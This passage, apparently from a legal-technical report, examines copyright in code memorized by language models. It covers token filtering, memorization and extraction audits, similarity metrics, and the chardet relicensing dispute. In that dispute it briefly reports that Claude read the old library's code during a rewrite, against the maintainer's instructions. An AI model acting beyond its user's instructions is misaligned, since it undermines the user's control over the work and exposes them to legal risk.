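Each function in the list adjusts the whole day's plan for the courier's comfort. For example, `spare_the_stairs` spaces out deliveries to upper floors. If the programmer could have divided this work in many other ways, or used a single scoring formula, and still produced equally good plans at the same speed, then copyright protects the text of her code and probably the way she organized it. Anyone may still write a planner that spaces out these deliveries.

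Most individual tokens in that passage, such as `for` and `return`, are ordinary, but they count as protected here because copyright covers the passage as a whole, just as it covers a sentence made of dictionary words. The same applies to docstrings, the descriptions programmers put at the top of Python functions. A docstring that only lists the inputs would probably belong with the filtered material, but the sample in the table is in the programmer's own words.

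In total, 300 tokens are protected, 380 are filtered out and 140 are disputed. The remaining 180 are the license header. So although the model memorized the whole file, the owner has a strong claim to only 30% of it.

### Where two lawyers would disagree

The main dispute is over the signatures. The programmer's lawyer would cite the Federal Circuit's ruling for Oracle and point out that the programmer could have called `plan_day` almost anything. The model developer's lawyer would cite *Lotus* and say that other companies' programs will stop working if the names change. If the programmer's lawyer wins, the protected part grows from 300 tokens to 440.

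The lawyers should first find out who designed the interface. If the programmer wrote her module to fit someone else's dispatch software, she only copied the names the software requires, and she can't claim the 140 tokens. If she designed the interface herself, the court's choice of rule matters more than any further evidence.

They might also disagree about the error handling. Oracle won a jury verdict over nine lines of range checks, while Compulife lost most of its claim over an ordinary web form. To help settle the question, someone could give several programmers a description of the task, without the file, and compare what they write. The developer has a good case for merger or scènes à faire if most of them check the same things in nearly the same words, and the programmer has a good case against those defenses if their versions vary widely. Asking the model to write the alternatives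 would not work, because it has memorized the original and may reproduce it.

The programmer's copyright in the original structure looks safe, but the developer's lawyer might argue that the list of passes is a method, or that outside requirements produced it. A specification could settle the second point. If a customer's contract required a lunch break and listed the adjustments in this order, the programmer had little choice. The specification would have to predate her code, because one written afterwards to describe it shows only what she chose.

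Prior code can help either side. If the 120 tokens of Dijkstra's method match a textbook's listing word for word, the programmer can't claim them, but the textbook's author may have a claim to any part that the merger doctrine leaves protectable. If an older repository already contains `spare_the_stairs`, the programmer may not be the author of the code that best supports her claim.

The *Quake* function has evidence of all three kinds. Lomont's other constants are alternative implementations, the standard format for storing fractions is a specification, and the 1986 paper is prior work. Most files lack such evidence, so the result may depend on who has the burden of proof.

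### The license header

The remaining 180 tokens need separate treatment for three reasons.

The programmer probably didn't write the GPL notice. Like id, she took it from a template and added her name, a date and the name of her program, so there is little in it that she could own. The text is also common. GitHub (2021) found that the GPL came up more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training. Unlearning the notice because it appears in one file would make the model worse at writing it for the many people who want to use the license, and would protect no one's expression.

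Second, the header is copyright management information. If a developer trained a model to forget the notice but left it able to reproduce the code, the programmer would have a better argument than the plaintiffs had in *Doe v. GitHub*, because she could point to a deliberate act aimed at her notice. She might still lose, because the output would be new text.

Third, the license requires the notice. If the model forgets the header but keeps the code, each copy it produces is harder to use lawfully.

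Privacy tools can erase a copyright notice that a license requires copiers to keep. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeEraser, an unlearning method that targets chosen segments of a file and tries to preserve the code around them. On the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it reduced memorization of the targeted samples by 93.89% and kept 99.00% of the model's performance. This is encouraging for removing 300 tokens out of 1,000. But the method is designed to remove sensitive data such as passwords and email addresses, and one of the paper's examples of memorization is a copyright line containing an author's name and email address. Data protection law may entitle the author to have that line erased, even though the license requires anyone who copies the code to keep it.

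Keeping the header in the model doesn't ensure correct attribution either. Chu and colleagues give the example "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." The model correctly predicted ordinary words such as "part" and "of", but replaced EasyBuild with PyGithub, another project. Copilot made the same kind of mistake when it credited V. Petkov with the *Quake* function. The template appears thousands of times in training data and each author's name much less often, so models tend to remember the template better.

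It makes sense to decide about the code first. If the model can still reproduce the protected 300 tokens, the developer should leave the header alone and find a reliable way to supply the correct notice. If the model has forgotten them, the 380 filtered tokens need no notice, and only the disputed signatures might need one. After that, privacy is the only good reason to remove the programmer's name, and there is no reason to remove the template.

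### Automating the sorting

A lawyer can sort one memorized file by hand, but a developer may have thousands. GitHub's own study of Copilot was one of the first attempts to sort memorized code, and it relied on people for the difficult part. GitHub took 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees while it was in development. Using software, GitHub found 473 that shared a sequence of at least 60 words, counting punctuation, with the training data. Removing near duplicates left 185.

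GitHub's researcher then manually set aside 144 suggestions that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or straightforward code with few natural variations. The last group is close to what the merger doctrine excludes from copyright. The other 41 suggestions counted as real recitations, about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool.

GitHub labeled suggestions by whether they seemed like quotations, which is a different question from whether copyright protects them. The 41 recitations included the text of the GPL. GitHub also put each suggestion into a single category, so a passage with one distinctive comment and ten standard lines counted entirely as a recitation. Several developers helped label the suggestions and reported being unsure in 34 cases, less than 10%. Lawyers applying the legal test would probably be unsure more often.

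All 41 recitations, which a careful reader had judged to be copied, appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. A developer who exempted any code found in more than a hundred files would therefore have missed most of them.

Researchers have since used AI models to imitate the legal test in other media. *CopyJudge* (2025) does this for pictures. Models that can interpret images break a picture into its elements and remove the unoriginal ones. Several models then debate how similar the rest is to another picture, and another makes the final decision. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applies EU law to fiction. Its system, PSALM, uses a language model to score similarity in narrative voice, character development, plot structure, world-building and the order of scenes, then combines the scores.

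Neither system would transfer easily to software. Code has no characters or plot, and PSALM's categories come from court decisions and literary theory about expressive works. The harder problem is that filtering code depends on facts often missing from the file. A language model can recognize that a loop looks standard, but it can't tell from the text of `plan_day` whether other companies' programs call it, or from the text of the *Quake* function that Greg Walsh wrote it at Ardent.

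A language model could still produce a useful first draft of the sorting by labeling the imports, the license template and the well-known algorithms, and listing the evidence needed for everything else. A developer using one should check its labels against files that lawyers have already sorted, and have a person review any passage the model marks to be filtered out because it looks ordinary.

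## Testing whether an output was copied from a particular file

The programmer who wrote the courier module has to prove copying in fact, and the technical evidence usually comes from a memorization audit. The auditor chooses files and prompts, has the model generate text, compares that text with the files, and works out whether the model would have written the same thing without training on those files.

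The audit should cover the whole file, including parts a court would later filter out, because a misspelling in a standard error message can still show where the output came from.

### Choosing files and establishing access

An auditor who receives a complaint starts with the owner's file and every other copy of it in the training data. The other copies matter because a model can learn a programmer's code from someone else's repository, and indirect copying also counts as copying. The model's developer can search its own records for these copies, but outsiders usually can't because companies rarely disclose what they trained their code models on (*Learned or Memorized?*, 2026).

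Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether its training data included a particular item. The simplest method assumes that a model predicts its training data better than other text. Researchers often grade these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training item above a random item that wasn't in the training data. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

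Code is difficult for such methods because much of it is predictable no matter who wrote it. For example, Python requires a colon after `for item in orders`. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 47 conventions of this kind and introduces SynPrune, a method that ignores the tokens determined by these conventions. Those tokens made up 38.4% of the functions in the paper's test. On four models with roughly 3 to 6 billion parameters, SynPrune scored an AUC of about 0.6, while none of the older methods exceeded 0.52.

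That is a weak result, and part of it may be an artifact of function length. The training functions averaged 14 lines and the others 25, and models tend to predict tokens better in long functions because they have more context. This could explain why most of the older methods did worse than guessing. As printed, SynPrune's formula labels code as training data when its remaining tokens are harder to predict, which reverses the usual assumption. If that is not a misprint, the method may partly be detecting short functions. It missed at most 19% of the training functions with 55 tokens or fewer, but 66% to 87% of the longer ones.

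*AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method called PAC, which randomly swaps tokens in a file and compares the model's predictions for the original with its predictions for the altered versions. Random swaps break a program's syntax, so the altered versions make a poor comparison. AST-PAC parses the code first and swaps like with like, such as one variable declaration for another. In tests on Java files, the simplest method had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.64 and PAC 0.58 to 0.71. AST-PAC improved on PAC for large, complex files but did worse on small files and on files with many comments and names.

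A method that ranks the wrong file higher three times in ten can help an auditor decide which files to examine, but it is poor evidence about any one of them. Even perfect membership inference would prove only access to the file. In a lawsuit, the copyright owner can usually get a better answer by demanding the training records.

### How likely the model is to produce the file

The auditor next prompts the model with the first part of the file and checks whether it continues with the rest. Many researchers have the model pick the most likely token at every step, which produces a single answer. Most products choose tokens with some randomness, so a better measure is extraction probability, the chance that the model produces the target text after a given prompt. It is the product of the target's token probabilities, so a 50-token target has an extraction probability of about 22% if each token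 has probability 0.97, and about 0.5% if each has 0.90. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can calculate this without generating any text.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the single-answer method can miss memorized text. When prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text. But the answer it gave when it always picked the most likely token differed slightly from the book, so a test that checked only that answer for an exact match would have found nothing. Counting that answer and one other close variant raised the total chance to at least 36%.

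A text has too many close variants to count them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token original in at most two places. The paper's method examines only the likeliest continuations and calculates a minimum figure, using about as much compute as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of passages that the researchers could extract from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

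Audits of code need to allow for small changes too, because models often rename variables to suit the user's program. Counting changed tokens handles this badly, since renaming a variable that occurs eight times makes eight changes, more than the five that the researchers allowed in some of their tests. An auditor could replace every name with a placeholder before comparing, but should also report the comparison with the original names, because matching unusual names are some of the best evidence of copying.

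A high extraction probability does not prove memorization. Consider these lines:

```python
with open(path) as f:
    for line in f:
        line = line.strip()
        if not line:
            continue
```

Thousands of programs contain similar code, so a capable model could assign nearly every token a probability of 0.97 without having trained on the file in question.

### Comparing the output with the file

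Short matches are weak evidence of copying. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. Each added word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so a longer match is less likely to be a coincidence. The minimum comes from research on prose. Code is more repetitive, and 50 tokens of it may be only half a dozen ordinary lines.

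An output may also match many files, and the auditor then has to find its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) presents a search tool for this. The tool first narrows a large collection to the 100 most similar snippets, then ranks them with Winnowing, an established plagiarism-detection method that compares fingerprints of short character sequences. In a test on 100,000 snippets, with some names changed, it did about as well as Winnowing alone on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. It is also much faster on large collections.

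Gurioli and colleagues caution that a match does not establish memorization. It does not identify the original author either, because the most similar file in the collection may itself be a copy.

### Whether the model would have written it anyway

If the model trained on the file, the developer can still argue that it would have written the same code anyway. The most direct test is counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define for a training item *x*:

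memorization of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The researchers trained 400 small models for each of three collections of documents. Each model trained on a random quarter of its collection, so a given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The researchers measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. The models being compared must be trained the same way on samples of the same size from the same collection. Averaging over many models prevents one unusual training run from having too much effect on the result.

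A news report about a particular Texas student scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that had not seen it. A formulaic article about stock options scored only 0.036, because models could learn its wording from nearly identical articles without seeing it.

A low score is correct for a formula but may be wrong for a popular open-source file. If 500 repositories contain the courier module, removing one copy from the training data will hardly affect the model, so the score will be close to zero even if the model can recite the whole module. For a copyright case, the auditor should remove every copy, including slightly altered ones, but keep code that other programmers wrote independently. The comparison then shows what the model could have written using only other people's work.

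Training a large model even twice for one complaint would be expensive, so researchers use substitutes. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared open models with versions saved before a later stage of training. Their main subject is functional memorization, but they also measured near-verbatim copying. They prompted both versions with a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. They counted the function as memorized if the later version's output scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, and the earlier version's output did not. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions met both conditions.

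OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions near-verbatim, but its earlier version had already reproduced 1.2%. An auditor who tested only the later version would have attributed all of the copying to the new training data. Still, the earlier version is an imperfect control because it may have been trained on some of the same code. If both versions reproduce a function, the function could be generic, or the earlier version could have already memorized it.

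An auditor without a suitable earlier version can compare the file with similar text that the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a statistical test. For code, the auditor might collect 999 functions in the same language and of similar length, all written after the model's training ended. The auditor then prompts the model in the same way for each of them and for the disputed function, and ranks the extraction probabilities:

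p = (1 + number of new functions scoring at least as high) ÷ (number of new functions + 1)

If the disputed function ranks above all 999 comparison functions, p is 1 in 1,000. A function that the model had not seen, and that resembled the others in every relevant way, would rank that high about once in 1,000 tests. The p-value is not the probability that the model created the output independently. An auditor who tested 10,000 unseen functions would expect about ten to pass by luck.

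Longer passages are better evidence of memorization because a model is less likely to complete them by prediction alone. In the paper's experiments on Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of 10-token passages from its training data, but the test allowed for a rate of 1.84% on passages it had never seen. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50-token passages, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

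Finding clean comparison material is harder for code. New repositories often include old libraries, so Li and colleagues searched GitHub for each new function's name, variables and calls to check that it was original. Programmers also now write much of their code with AI, and a model is likely to assign high probability to code that another model wrote. Using such functions for comparison would set the threshold for detecting memorization too high and could hide real memorization, which would favor the developer.

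The same test can detect memorization that no user would see. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigned to a newer novel by the same author. They concluded that the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but would reproduce only 12.3% verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages were so improbable that generating one, at 1,000 attempts a second, would take several times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that the model would almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. Memorized text that fails the second condition may matter if a court treats the weights as a copy, but it cannot explain an output that a user received.

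### A numerical standard for striking similarity

Courts can accept striking similarity in place of proof of access, but they have no numerical test for it. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to derive one by experiment in *LiCoEval*. They used WizardCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, and chose 10,000 Python functions that were in that data and 10,000 that almost certainly were not. The second group came from files under restrictive licenses, which the builders of the training set had tried to exclude, and the researchers removed any function that resembled one in the training data. They gave the model everything above each function's body, including the file's opening comments and the docstring, and had it generate the body.

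The output was usually closer to the original for functions that the model had seen. But some of its versions of unseen functions were identical to the originals, so similarity alone could not prove copying. The researchers settled on four requirements:

- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
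- The output scores above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity.
- At least one comment is identical.

WizardCoder's output met all four requirements for 24 of the seen functions and none of the unseen ones. In a second test, with new functions and an additional model, another 33 outputs met them, all from seen functions. Five developers and three software lawyers compared these 33 outputs with the originals and, on average, ruled out independent creation for 32 of them.

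The requirements produce few false alarms, at least for the two models in the experiment, but they probably miss a lot of copying, particularly when the original has no comments. The requirements also need recalibrating for stronger models, which are better at predicting code outside their training data.

Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files. Whenever an output met the standard, they asked the model which license applied. The table shows the three models that were best at coding and the two with the highest and lowest rates of copying.

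| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct license, permissive | Correct license, copyleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% | 0 of 4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | – | – |

Of the 14 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified any copyleft licenses (the GPL and others with similar conditions), but there were too few cases to say much about the other models.

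These rates come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear how often today's leading models would meet the standard. In 2026, Meeus and colleagues found rates of 0.3% to 1.0%, but they used open models and a different test. LiCoEval's rates probably also overstate copying of ordinary code, because half of its functions came from files that appeared in at least 54 projects.

A more serious problem is that none of the four requirements tests whether the file and the output share a common source, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A programmer had written a function called `winner()` that reads data from Google Sheets. WizardCoder's version had six identical comments and almost all the same variable names, and a reviewer thought the match in names "hard to come by in standalone creations". But the comments and most of the names come from a sample program that Google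 published to teach people how to use Sheets. The programmer had adapted it and left in a docstring about "basic usage of the Sheets API". The programmer changed the sample to store the data in a list called `listofstuff`, but at that point the model's output continues with Google's version. The model almost certainly copied from Google's sample or one of its many other copies, so an auditor has to check for a common source separately.

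### When the prompt supplies the code

The prompt in the `winner()` test also contained two names the programmer had chosen, `TOK_FILE` and `CRED_FILE`, so their appearance in the output is not evidence of memorization. Haviv and colleagues object more broadly that extraction experiments overlook the user, who starts the process, decides how specific the prompt is and may supply much of the work. In the *Getty* case, for example, the agency got Stable Diffusion to produce its trademark by imitating the grammar and structure of real Getty captions.

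A prompt can make a model output text that was not in its training data, so a match with a file does not by itself prove copying. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had never seen, and it repeated both equally well. They also tested a method that searches for a short prompt that will produce a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

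Prompts can also leak text in subtler ways that mislead researchers. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The paper used prompts containing detailed summaries of each passage, in the original order, and counted matches as short as five words across 100 attempts per passage. It excluded text that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, but a model could still reassemble names and phrases from the summary into a matching sentence. The paper did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorization. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper published the criticism partly because people involved in copyright lawsuits had asked about citing the paper as evidence.

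The same thing can happen with code. Suppose the auditor's prompt includes this line from the courier module:

```python
PASSES = (spare_the_stairs, settle_neighbours, leave_room_for_lunch)
```

If the model then writes a function called `spare_the_stairs`, the name is not evidence of copying, and a capable model could guess roughly what the function does. If the output also reproduces the programmer's way of spacing out the deliveries and a joke in a comment, those details are hard to attribute to the prompt.

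The best way to check whether the prompt gave away the output is to give the same prompt to a model that never trained on the file, since anything the prompt gives away will help both models. Suppose the model trained on the file produces the next 50 tokens 22% of the time, and the other produces them once in a million attempts. The prompt can't account for that difference. If no such comparison model exists, the auditor can use equally long prompts from files the model did not train on. Either way, the auditor should exclude everything in the prompt from the comparison.

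With those controls, a long prompt doesn't weaken the evidence of copying in fact, but it may still affect who is responsible for the copy and how much harm it does. Haviv and colleagues point to a case about a remote video recorder, in which a court held that the customers who chose the programs, not the company that ran the system, made the recordings. A developer could similarly argue that a user who pastes in half a file and asks for the rest makes the copy. This argument is weaker when the user types only a short request, as Tim Davis did with Copilot, and the Munich court rejected it for simple prompts.

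Long prompts are also more normal for code than for novels. A coding assistant often sends the model the open file automatically, so a programmer editing an old copy of a library may prompt the model with hundreds of lines of it without intending to extract anything. An auditor should therefore test several kinds of prompt, from a one-line description to all the code that comes before the target, and report each result separately. If the model reproduces the courier module from a one-line description, many users may receive it. If the model reproduces the module only when given the first 60 lines, it has still memorized the rest, but a judge considering an injunction would have less reason to think that the copyright owner faces continuing harm.

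## Whether similarity scores match the legal tests

If an audit shows that a model copied the courier module, the programmer still has to prove substantial similarity. Researchers have many ways to measure how similar two programs are, but nearly all of them give a line the same weight whether or not copyright covers it. A score can therefore be high when all the matching code is free for anyone to use, or low even though the model copied the part the programmer owns.

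### Scoring two outputs against one file

Without its license header, the courier module has 820 tokens. A court would probably filter out 380 of them. Another 140 are disputed interface signatures, and the remaining 300 are protected structure and comments. Suppose one user receives Output A, which repeats the 520 filtered and disputed tokens but plans the courier's day in a new way. Another user receives Output B, a different program that repeats 240 of the protected tokens and nothing else from the file.

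| What the auditor counts | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 820 tokens | 63% | 29% |
| Share of the 300 protected tokens | 0% | 80% |
| Share of 440 protected tokens, if the signatures count | 32% | 55% |

A tool that flags any output containing half of a file would flag A and pass B, when it should probably do the opposite. B contains most of the code that clearly belongs to the programmer, and A contains none of it. If a court followed the Federal Circuit and protected the signatures, A would contain about a third of the protected expression and might infringe as well, though B would still contain more. Since the courts disagree about interfaces, the auditor should report a score under each rule. Neither score decides the case, because courts also consider how important the copied part is.

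Output A's new planning code shares words such as `for` and `return` with the programmer's protected passages, so a tool that counted each one as a match would give A a score above zero. The tool should count a protected token only when the token is part of a longer matching run, and the auditor should set the minimum length before looking at the results.

### Four types of clone

Software engineers call copied or equivalent code a clone and distinguish four types. Meeus and colleagues, who used the classification in their study of functional memorization, take it from a 2007 survey. Here is a short function followed by a clone of each type:

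```python
def late_fee(days):            # original
    # the second letter is never as polite
    return 2 + 3 * days

def late_fee(days):            # Type I: new spacing or comments
    return 2 + 3 * days

def penalty(d):                # Type II: new names as well
    return 2 + 3 * d

def penalty(d):                # Type III: changed statements as well
    if d == 0:
        return 0
    return 2 + 3 * d

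def penalty(d):                # Type IV: same behavior, different code
    total = 2
    for _ in range(d):
        total += 3
    return total
```

The classification follows how hard a clone is to detect, which has little to do with how much protected expression it contains. The fee formula is a method, and there are few ways to write it, so the programmer might own only the joke in the comment, which none of the four clones contains. A program that kept the joke but calculated something else would not count as a clone, yet it would be the only copy she could complain about. In the courier module, comments and docstrings make up a third of the protected tokens, so a tool that strips them before comparing code leaves out a third of what the owner could claim.

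In longer programs, clones of Types I to III can all infringe, because changing the names and a few statements keeps the programmer's arrangement of the code. A Type IV clone is usually lawful unless it also follows a protected structure.

### Measures of shared text

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that two texts share. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing the distance by the length of the original and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. BLEU, developed to grade machine translation, counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four tokens also occur in the original.

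Suppose the original line is `total = price * count` and the copy is `total = price * quantity`. Each has five tokens, and the first four match, so the longest common substring covers 0.80 of the line. Edit similarity is also 0.80, because one replacement turns the copy into the original. For BLEU, four of the five single tokens match, along with three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-token sequences. Multiplying those fractions and taking the fourth root gives about 0.67. Meeus and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for near-verbatim copying, so one new name puts the line's BLEU score below it. A single change matters less in a longer function, but changing a name that occurs in many lines can have the same effect.

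One example is a function that builds a web request for Baidu Translate, an online translation service. The model trained on the function scored 0.77 on BLEU, while the reference model, an earlier version saved before that training, scored 0.51. But the longest common substring covered the same share, 0.36, for both models. That substring was probably the list of parameter descriptions, most of which both models could copy from the prompt.

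A long run of code that appears in both the model's output and the original, but not in the prompt, is mainly evidence of copying in fact. Scheffler and colleagues rejected edit distance as a measure of substantial similarity. It measures how much of a work was copied, not how important the copied part is, and it gives the same score to a copied novel and a copied list of facts. It also fails when someone reorders passages or translates them into another language.

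Similarity scores fit the law best when copyright protection is thin and only near-identical copying infringes. An auditor who has already removed the unprotected tokens can then use edit distance to estimate how close an output comes to near-identical copying. For a file with more creative choices, a low similarity score is weaker evidence that the output doesn't infringe, because a court may also protect the file's structure.

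### Plagiarism detectors

Teachers use plagiarism detectors to compare students' answers to the same assignment, so the tools have to recognize a copy even when a student has changed the names in the code. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of simplified tokens, such as "assignment" or "start of loop", and discards the names and formatting, so it treats `total = price * count` and `total = price * quantity` as identical. It then finds the longest run of tokens that appears in both sequences, sets it aside, and repeats the search until no run above a minimum length remains. The score is the fraction of tokens that these runs cover.

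MOSS, a detector from Stanford, uses Winnowing, which converts every short sequence of characters into a number and keeps a sample of those numbers as the program's fingerprint. The sampling rule guarantees that two programs sharing a long enough passage will have at least one number in common. A newer tool, Dolos, takes its fingerprints from syntax trees, which represent a program's structure.

In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts to use such tools to audit code models for infringement. They collected code from more than four million GitHub repositories and turned about 950,000 function signatures, with their comments, into prompts. Each model wrote ten completions per prompt. The researchers compared each completion with the original code using JPlag and Dolos, took the higher score, and counted anything above 0.5 as potential plagiarism. They estimated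 that the chance of at least one such score in a sample of 50 completions was 64% for GitHub Copilot and 75% for Codex, the OpenAI model behind early versions of Copilot.

Those percentages sound worse than they are. If the 50 draws were independent, a 64% chance of at least one high score means that only about 2% of draws scored above 0.5, and each draw may already have been the best of ten completions. The study also included no comparison with functions that the models had not seen. A CodeGen model with 350 million parameters had a 94% chance of at least one high score, while one with 2.7 billion had an 88% chance. Larger models normally memorize more, so the scores probably reflect similarities in the shape of short functions as well as copying. The models are also long out of date. Ning Zhang, one of the researchers, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Analyzing generative AIs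 copyright crisis* that the tool provides a risk score and that courts must decide whether code infringes.

For substantial similarity, the larger difficulty is that JPlag discards names and comments, which may be the only creative choices in a short function. It keeps mostly the order of operations, which the task often dictates. The tools are better suited to finding files for a person to compare.

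### The scores in the chardet dispute

The dispute over the Python library chardet was partly about similarity scores. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Claude and changed its license from the LGPL to the MIT license. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that a rewrite by people with "ample exposure" to the old code could not drop the old license. Blanchard replied that a comparison tool had found almost no similarity between version 7.0.0 and its predecessors.

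Blanchard later published the scores in *chardet rewrite controversy*, along with transcripts of his sessions with Claude. He accepts that Claude was trained on the old code and that it read some of that code during the project, against his instructions. The largest exposure was a 567-line file that Claude read in full, though he says it did so after finishing the new detection engine. Because he concedes access, his defense depends on showing that version 7.0.0 contains no protected expression from the old versions.

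He used JPlag and Copydetect, which uses Winnowing, as MOSS does. JPlag's average score is twice the number of matching tokens divided by the combined length of both programs. Its maximum score is the number of matching tokens divided by the length of the shorter program. Copydetect gives the average and the maximum over individual files.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
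|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |

The most striking similarity score, 0.04%, is the least informative because the two versions differ so much in size. Version 6.0.0 contained about 283,000 lines of automatically generated language data, while all of 7.0.0 has about 4,000 lines. Blanchard's figures imply that even if every line of 7.0.0 had come from 6.0.0, the average similarity would have been only about 3%. The same effect appears between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, which have an average similarity of 3.30% even though Blanchard calls 6.0.0 a derivative of the earlier code and the detection code hardly changed.

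The maximum of 1.30% is better evidence. It comes from three matches totaling 47 tokens, and Blanchard prints all of them. Two are ordinary import statements and the setup of a command-line tool. In the third, JPlag matched a list of language codes with a series of unrelated assignments. Copydetect's 59.21% is misleadingly high, because it comes from a three-line file that starts the program, and almost every Python package has one like it. In both cases, only reading the matching code showed whether it contained anything protected.

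The table also shows that a fixed threshold means little. Version 3.0.0 continued from 2.3.0 with new naming conventions and a few new features, but JPlag scored the pair below the 50% at which Yu and colleagues suspected plagiarism, while Copydetect scored it at 72%.

A low score does not rule out copied structure either. Corbet notes that if an AI system translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity score would be low, but most people would still consider the result derived from the original. Blanchard addresses this by applying the *Altai* test himself. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score, while 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 successive stages that narrow the candidates. He also argues that independent programs from Google and others use the same basic techniques as 7.0.0, which suggests that the task dictates them. This is stronger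 evidence than the scores, although he has an interest in the result and no court has examined his analysis.

In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had identified copyrightable expression from earlier versions in 7.0.0. He saw no basis so far for requiring the LGPL. Fontana was right to focus on copyrightable expression, since Pilgrim would need to identify some that survived, and a low similarity score does not rule that out.

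### Syntax trees and embeddings

CodeBLEU adds two comparisons to BLEU's count of shared sequences: how many branches of the original's syntax tree also occur in the output's tree, and whether values pass between variables in the same way. A related measure, TSED, counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Researchers designed CodeBLEU to grade a program against a reference solution, where similar structure is a sign of quality.

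Measures that compare syntax trees can recognize a copy whose names have changed, and an auditor can use them to look for copied organization that text measures miss. But two programmers who write the same standard loop will produce nearly the same tree, so a tree score needs filtration as much as a text score does. These tools also usually compare single functions, whereas the structure a court is most likely to protect is the way a programmer divided a whole program.

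An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a piece of code, so that code with a similar meaning gets similar numbers. Researchers compare two embeddings by the angle between them and give identical directions a score of 1. In the Baidu example, one embedding model scored the reference model's version at 0.98 against the original, even though the two behaved differently in every test. Both functions build a request to Baidu Translate, and the score mostly reflects that shared purpose. Copyright doesn't protect a program's purpose, so a high embedding score is weak evidence of infringement. Embeddings are still useful for searching a large collection for code that a person or a more precise tool should examine.

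### Running the code

If a function's text has changed completely, an auditor can run the original and the model's version on the same inputs and compare what they do. Meeus and colleagues did this on a large scale in the June 2026 study that also measured near-verbatim copying. They used four open models: OLMo-3 with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, StarCoder with 15 billion and CrystalCoder with 7 billion. As reference models, they used earlier versions of OLMo-3 and CrystalCoder, and for StarCoder they used StarCoderBase, the general model that was trained further on Python to make StarCoder.

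The functions came from the models' training data and were 10 to 50 lines of Python, Java, C, Rust or Go. A small language model screened them for business rules, unpublished algorithms and other logic that an owner would expect to keep confidential, and only 7% to 10% passed. The researchers kept 5,000 from each collection except Rust and Go, where fewer were available.

Most real functions can't run by themselves, because they depend on other parts of a program, a database or a website. Meeus and colleagues gave this problem to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. For each function, the agent built stand-ins for whatever was missing. It wrote ten test inputs from the original code without looking at the models' versions. It then ran all three versions and compared everything an outside observer could detect, including results, error messages, printed text and changes to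 stored data:

functional similarity = number of inputs with identical behavior ÷ number of valid inputs

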